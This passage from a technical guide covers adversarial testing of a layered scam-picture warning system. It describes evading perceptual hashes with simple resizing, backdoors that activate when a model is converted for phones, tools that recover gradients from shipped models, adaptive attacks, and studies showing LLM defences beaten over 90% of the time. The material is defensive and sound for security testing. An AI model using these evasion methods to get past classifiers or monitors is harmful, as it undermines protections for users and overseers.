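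The defense made the hashes easier to evade with routine edits. In the study, cutting a picture's width and height by 10% never evaded the original NeuralHash, but it evaded the defended version 26.7% of the time. For SSCD, another hash tested, the rate rose from 2.0% to 79.3%. A sender who learns this can use a photo editor instead of a gradient-based attack.

DualShield also assumes that the platform draws the noise and runs the comparison, so it belongs on a server. To run it on a phone, the company would have to ship either the reference pictures or thousands of noisy hashes for each one. At 5,100 hashes per picture and 96 bits per hash, the hashes for a million pictures would take up about 61 gigabytes.

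## Testing the design with the weights in the attacker's hands

A designer who has chosen a local model, a server check and the powers of each still has to find out how often attackers can beat the combination. Suppose a messaging app warns its users about scam pictures, such as a fake notice from a bank with a payment code. It has three layers:

1. A classifier on the recipient's phone examines each incoming picture. If it flags one, the app covers the picture with a warning that the recipient can tap away. If the recipient has agreed to it, the app also sends the picture to the server.
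2. A secret image classifier on the server examines the picture.
3. A second program on the server reads the text in the picture and judges whether it asks for money or passwords.

If all three layers flag a picture, the service stops its sender from sending pictures for a day.

### What the testers need

The testers should receive the exact files that users will receive, and a description of every layer, threshold and random choice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the standard guide to such tests, applies an old rule of cryptography that a defence must hold even if attackers know how it works. The guide allows a small secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from queries. The weights of a server model meet this standard only partly, because replacing them means training a new model. The testers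 should therefore attack once without the server's weights, as an outside sender would, and once with them, to find out what a leak would do.

They should test each attacker and each kind of error separately:

| | Missed scam | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Alters a scam picture until the recipient's phone shows it without a warning | Alters a harmless picture so that people who forward it get suspended |
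| Device owner | Turns off his own warnings, which harms only himself | Sends the server forged flags about pictures from someone he dislikes |

A single success rate for the whole app would hide the differences between these cells. The sender only has to fool the phone's classifier to get a scam through, but he has to fool all three layers to get someone suspended.

Converting a model for phones can undo its robust training, and it can also activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant at full precision and becomes active when a standard tool converts the weights to 8-bit integers. A company that builds on someone else's pretrained model could test it at full precision, find nothing wrong, and ship the backdoor. Testers can use the full-precision model to search for attacks, but they should count an attack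 as successful only if the altered picture also fools the converted model inside the app, after the usual resizing and compression.

Phone formats often don't support computing gradients, but attackers can get around this with two tools that Huang and colleagues describe. REOM converts a shipped model back into a form that supports gradients, and TIM also reconstructs the app's code for preparing inputs and reading outputs.

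The company should repeat the tests at every release, including releases that change only the server, a threshold or the way the app compresses pictures. Any of these can change which pictures fool all three layers.

### What makes a test adaptive

An attack is adaptive if its designer has studied the defence and changed the attack to beat it. Running a well-known attack with its default settings doesn't qualify, however strong the attack is. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks and then to remove that obstacle.

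Sometimes an attack fails because it has the wrong goal. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, re-tested a defence that gives each category a dummy twin. A classifier with the category "cat" also has "dummy cat", and is trained to put altered pictures of cats there. The system then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, only tries to move a picture out of "cat", and the easiest way to do that is to move it into "dummy cat". Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the defence classified 58.61% of pictures correctly at a limit of 8/255. When Yu and colleagues changed the attack to lower both categories' scores together, accuracy fell to 29.52%. If the scam app's classifier had separate categories for "scam" and "altered scam" and the app warned about both, a test that only lowered the "scam" score would make the app look safer than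 it is.

In other cases the defence blocks the gradient. Rounding a number to one decimal place turns both 0.36 and 0.37 into 0.4, so a small change to the input has no effect and the gradient is zero. JPEG compression and low-precision models both round numbers. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the model's output but calculate the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a test of this remedy on AI agents that process web-shop pages as pictures. With JPEG compression, accuracy on attacked pages was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

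Some adaptive attacks need no gradients. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a three-layer defence for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. An attacker could defeat one layer just by reading its published rules and thresholds. The scam app's text reader may be vulnerable to the same attack, because a scammer who knows which phrases it detects can use others.

Defences have a poor record under such tests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that beat 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. In a competition with over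 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. The scam app's testers should therefore include people who rewrite and redesign scams by hand.

### Signs of a misleading result

A low success rate can mean that the defence works or that the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues list checks that help to tell these apart:

| Sign | What it suggests |
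|---|---|
| Success doesn't rise when the attacker may make larger changes | The search gets stuck, or the scoring is wrong |
| Success stays below 100% when changes are unlimited | The testers are applying the attack incorrectly |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The defence hides useful gradients |
| Random changes fool the model where the attack failed | The attack's search is too weak |
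| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The attack stopped too early |
| The attack still fails with the defence removed or its randomness fixed | The attack itself has a fault |

As with DINOHash's scores, a larger limit can't make an attacker less successful. With no limit, he can replace a scam picture with a blank one, which no working classifier would flag. That attack wouldn't be useful, but a test that fails to find it is faulty.

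A sound test also cannot show higher accuracy under attack than on ordinary pictures. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) attributes one such result to the scoring of DefendCLIP, a defence for the image model CLIP, which included pictures that the model had got wrong before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack leaves 20 of those correct. If the added noise makes the model classify 15 of the other 30 correctly, the test reports 35% accuracy, although the defence protected only 20 pictures. A stronger attack can add more noise and raise the reported accuracy. The tests by Singhi and colleagues described earlier showed both symptoms, but the cause in their case is unknown.

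The remedy in *ReACT-CLIP* is to attack only pictures that the model gets right beforehand. This is less suitable for a random defence, which may get the same picture wrong on one run and right on the next, so Zhang and colleagues attacked every picture when they re-tested the multi-resolution ensemble. Testers of other random defences can do the same, but should report separately how often the model was right without an attack.

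Zhang and colleagues also tested the original evaluation's attack on a version of the model whose last layer they had retrained so that every picture was certain to have a successful alteration nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

Errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A bug in Zhang and colleagues' first attempt let changes exceed the limit. They then had the attack program save its altered pictures and a separate program evaluate them on the original defence. The scam app's testers should do the same, and have the second program measure the size of every change.

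### When one picture fools all three layers

Suppose the testers alter harmless pictures to look like scams to the app. Their pictures fool the phone's classifier 12% of the time, the server's classifier 20% of the time and the text reader 30% of the time. The probability that a picture fools all three is:

P(all three) = P(phone) × P(server, given phone) × P(text reader, given phone and server)

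If the failures are independent, a picture fools all three layers 0.12 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72% of the time. But if every picture that fools the phone also fools the other two layers, the rate is 12%, the lowest of the three separate rates. It could also be zero, if the changes that fool one layer always cause another to catch the picture. The designer can't tell from the separate rates which case applies.

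| Overlap between failures | Share of prepared pictures that fool all three | Share of those that fool the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72% | 6% |
| Half of the pictures that fool one layer also fool the next | 3% | 25% |
| Complete | 12% | 100% |

The last column matters because the attacker can discard pictures that don't fool the phone's model, as he can with two checks in series. Even if the layers fail independently, 6% of the pictures he sends would fool all three.

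To measure the joint rate, the testers can proceed as follows:

1. They choose harmless pictures of the kinds people forward, and set aside pictures they used to develop the attacks.
2. They run several different attacks on each picture, aiming at the whole chain, and save the altered versions.
3. They put every saved version through the finished app and a copy of the server, and record all three verdicts in one row.
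4. They count the original picture as a success for the attacker if at least one version fooled all three layers.

The fourth step follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues to score each picture by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one attack works on pictures 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on pictures 21 to 60. Reporting only the better attack gives 40%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%. However, the testers must not combine verdicts on different versions of a picture. If one version fools the phone and the server and another fools the text reader, neither gets anyone suspended.

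### How many pictures to test

A joint rate of 0.7% may be tolerable where 2% isn't, but a small test can't distinguish them. A test on 100 pictures has an even chance of finding no successes if the true rate is 0.7%, and still a 13% chance if it is 2%.

The designer therefore needs a rule that a design with a 2% rate seldom passes and one with a 0.7% rate usually does. If the rule allows up to c successes in n independent trials, a design with a true rate p passes with probability:

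P(pass) = the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of n.

| Pictures tested | Successes allowed | Chance of passing at 2% | Chance of passing at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 13% | 50% |
| 149 | 0 | 5% | 35% |
| 660 | 7 | 5% | 90% |

A test on 149 pictures rejects most bad designs, but it also rejects about two thirds of the good ones. About 660 pictures are enough to reject bad designs and accept good ones reasonably well. Many published tests are much smaller. For example, the accuracy of 8.3% under the informed JPEG attack comes from 60 pages, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives an interval of 1.7% to 16.7% for it.

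The 660 trials have to start from 660 different pictures, because versions of the same picture tend to succeed or fail together. If the testers altered 66 pictures in ten ways each, and the results for versions of one picture had a correlation of 0.5, the 660 trials would give only as much information as about 660 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 120 independent ones. Even a larger sample covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and someone may find a better one soon after release.

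### Signs of attack after release

Attackers keep learning after the tests end. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that one guard for language models stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but attackers who revised their prompts after each failure got past it in roughly one episode in three. The scam app's attackers can revise their pictures against the phone's model in private, so the company may see only the final versions.

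Disagreement between the phone and the server can reveal forced false alarms. Suppose phones send 10,000 different flagged pictures on a normal day and the server rejects 20% of them. Chance alone would rarely move the number of rejections by more than about 120 from the usual 2,000, so 2,500 in a day would be worth investigating. The cause may be harmless, such as a bank's new advertisement that resembles a scam, so an engineer has to look at some of the pictures. This count will miss forced false alarms that the server also flags. Complaints from suspended users are more likely to reveal those, as referrals from Apple's reviewers would have in its photo-matching system.

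The server can also rerun the shipped classifier on each picture it receives. If a phone reports a flag but the server's copy gives a score far below the threshold, someone has probably forged the report or modified the app. Small differences are normal because of rounding.

Evasion is harder to notice, so the company must rely on the user reports and random samples described earlier. If the phone's classifier passes a reported picture and both server layers flag it, engineers can add slight noise to it and run the classifier again. A change in the verdict to "scam" suggests that someone adjusted the picture until it just passed. A careful attacker can evade this test by moving the picture's score further from the threshold.

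### Withdrawing a power from the local model

Before release, the company should decide which test findings would make it withdraw one of the system's powers, and who can withdraw it. The engineer on duty should be able to stop suspensions without waiting for a manager, because a day without suspensions does less harm than a day of wrongful ones. Restoring the power can wait until the system has passed the tests again and someone outside the product team has agreed.

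| Finding | What the company withdraws | What the app still does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pictures fool all three layers | Automatic suspensions | Warns recipients, while staff review serious cases |
| The server rejects far more flags than usual | Any consequence based on the phone's flag alone, apart from the warning | Warns recipients, with milder wording |
| Users report many scams that the phone passed | The rule that only flagged pictures go to the server | Sends pictures from unknown senders to the server, if the recipient agrees |

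Each fallback has to be in the app from the start, and the testers should attack it as they attack the normal design. The third fallback needs enough server capacity for the extra pictures. In Chromium's code, the switch to a server model comes with a daily limit on scans.

Users may fear that the company will use a remote switch to change what the phone looks for. The company can limit the switch to reducing the local model's powers, and require a public app update to add any. It should also expect attackers to trigger the fallback on purpose. If they forced so many false alarms that the company turned off all warnings, scammers could send their pictures unhindered, so even the weakest fallback should keep a warning that the recipient can dismiss.
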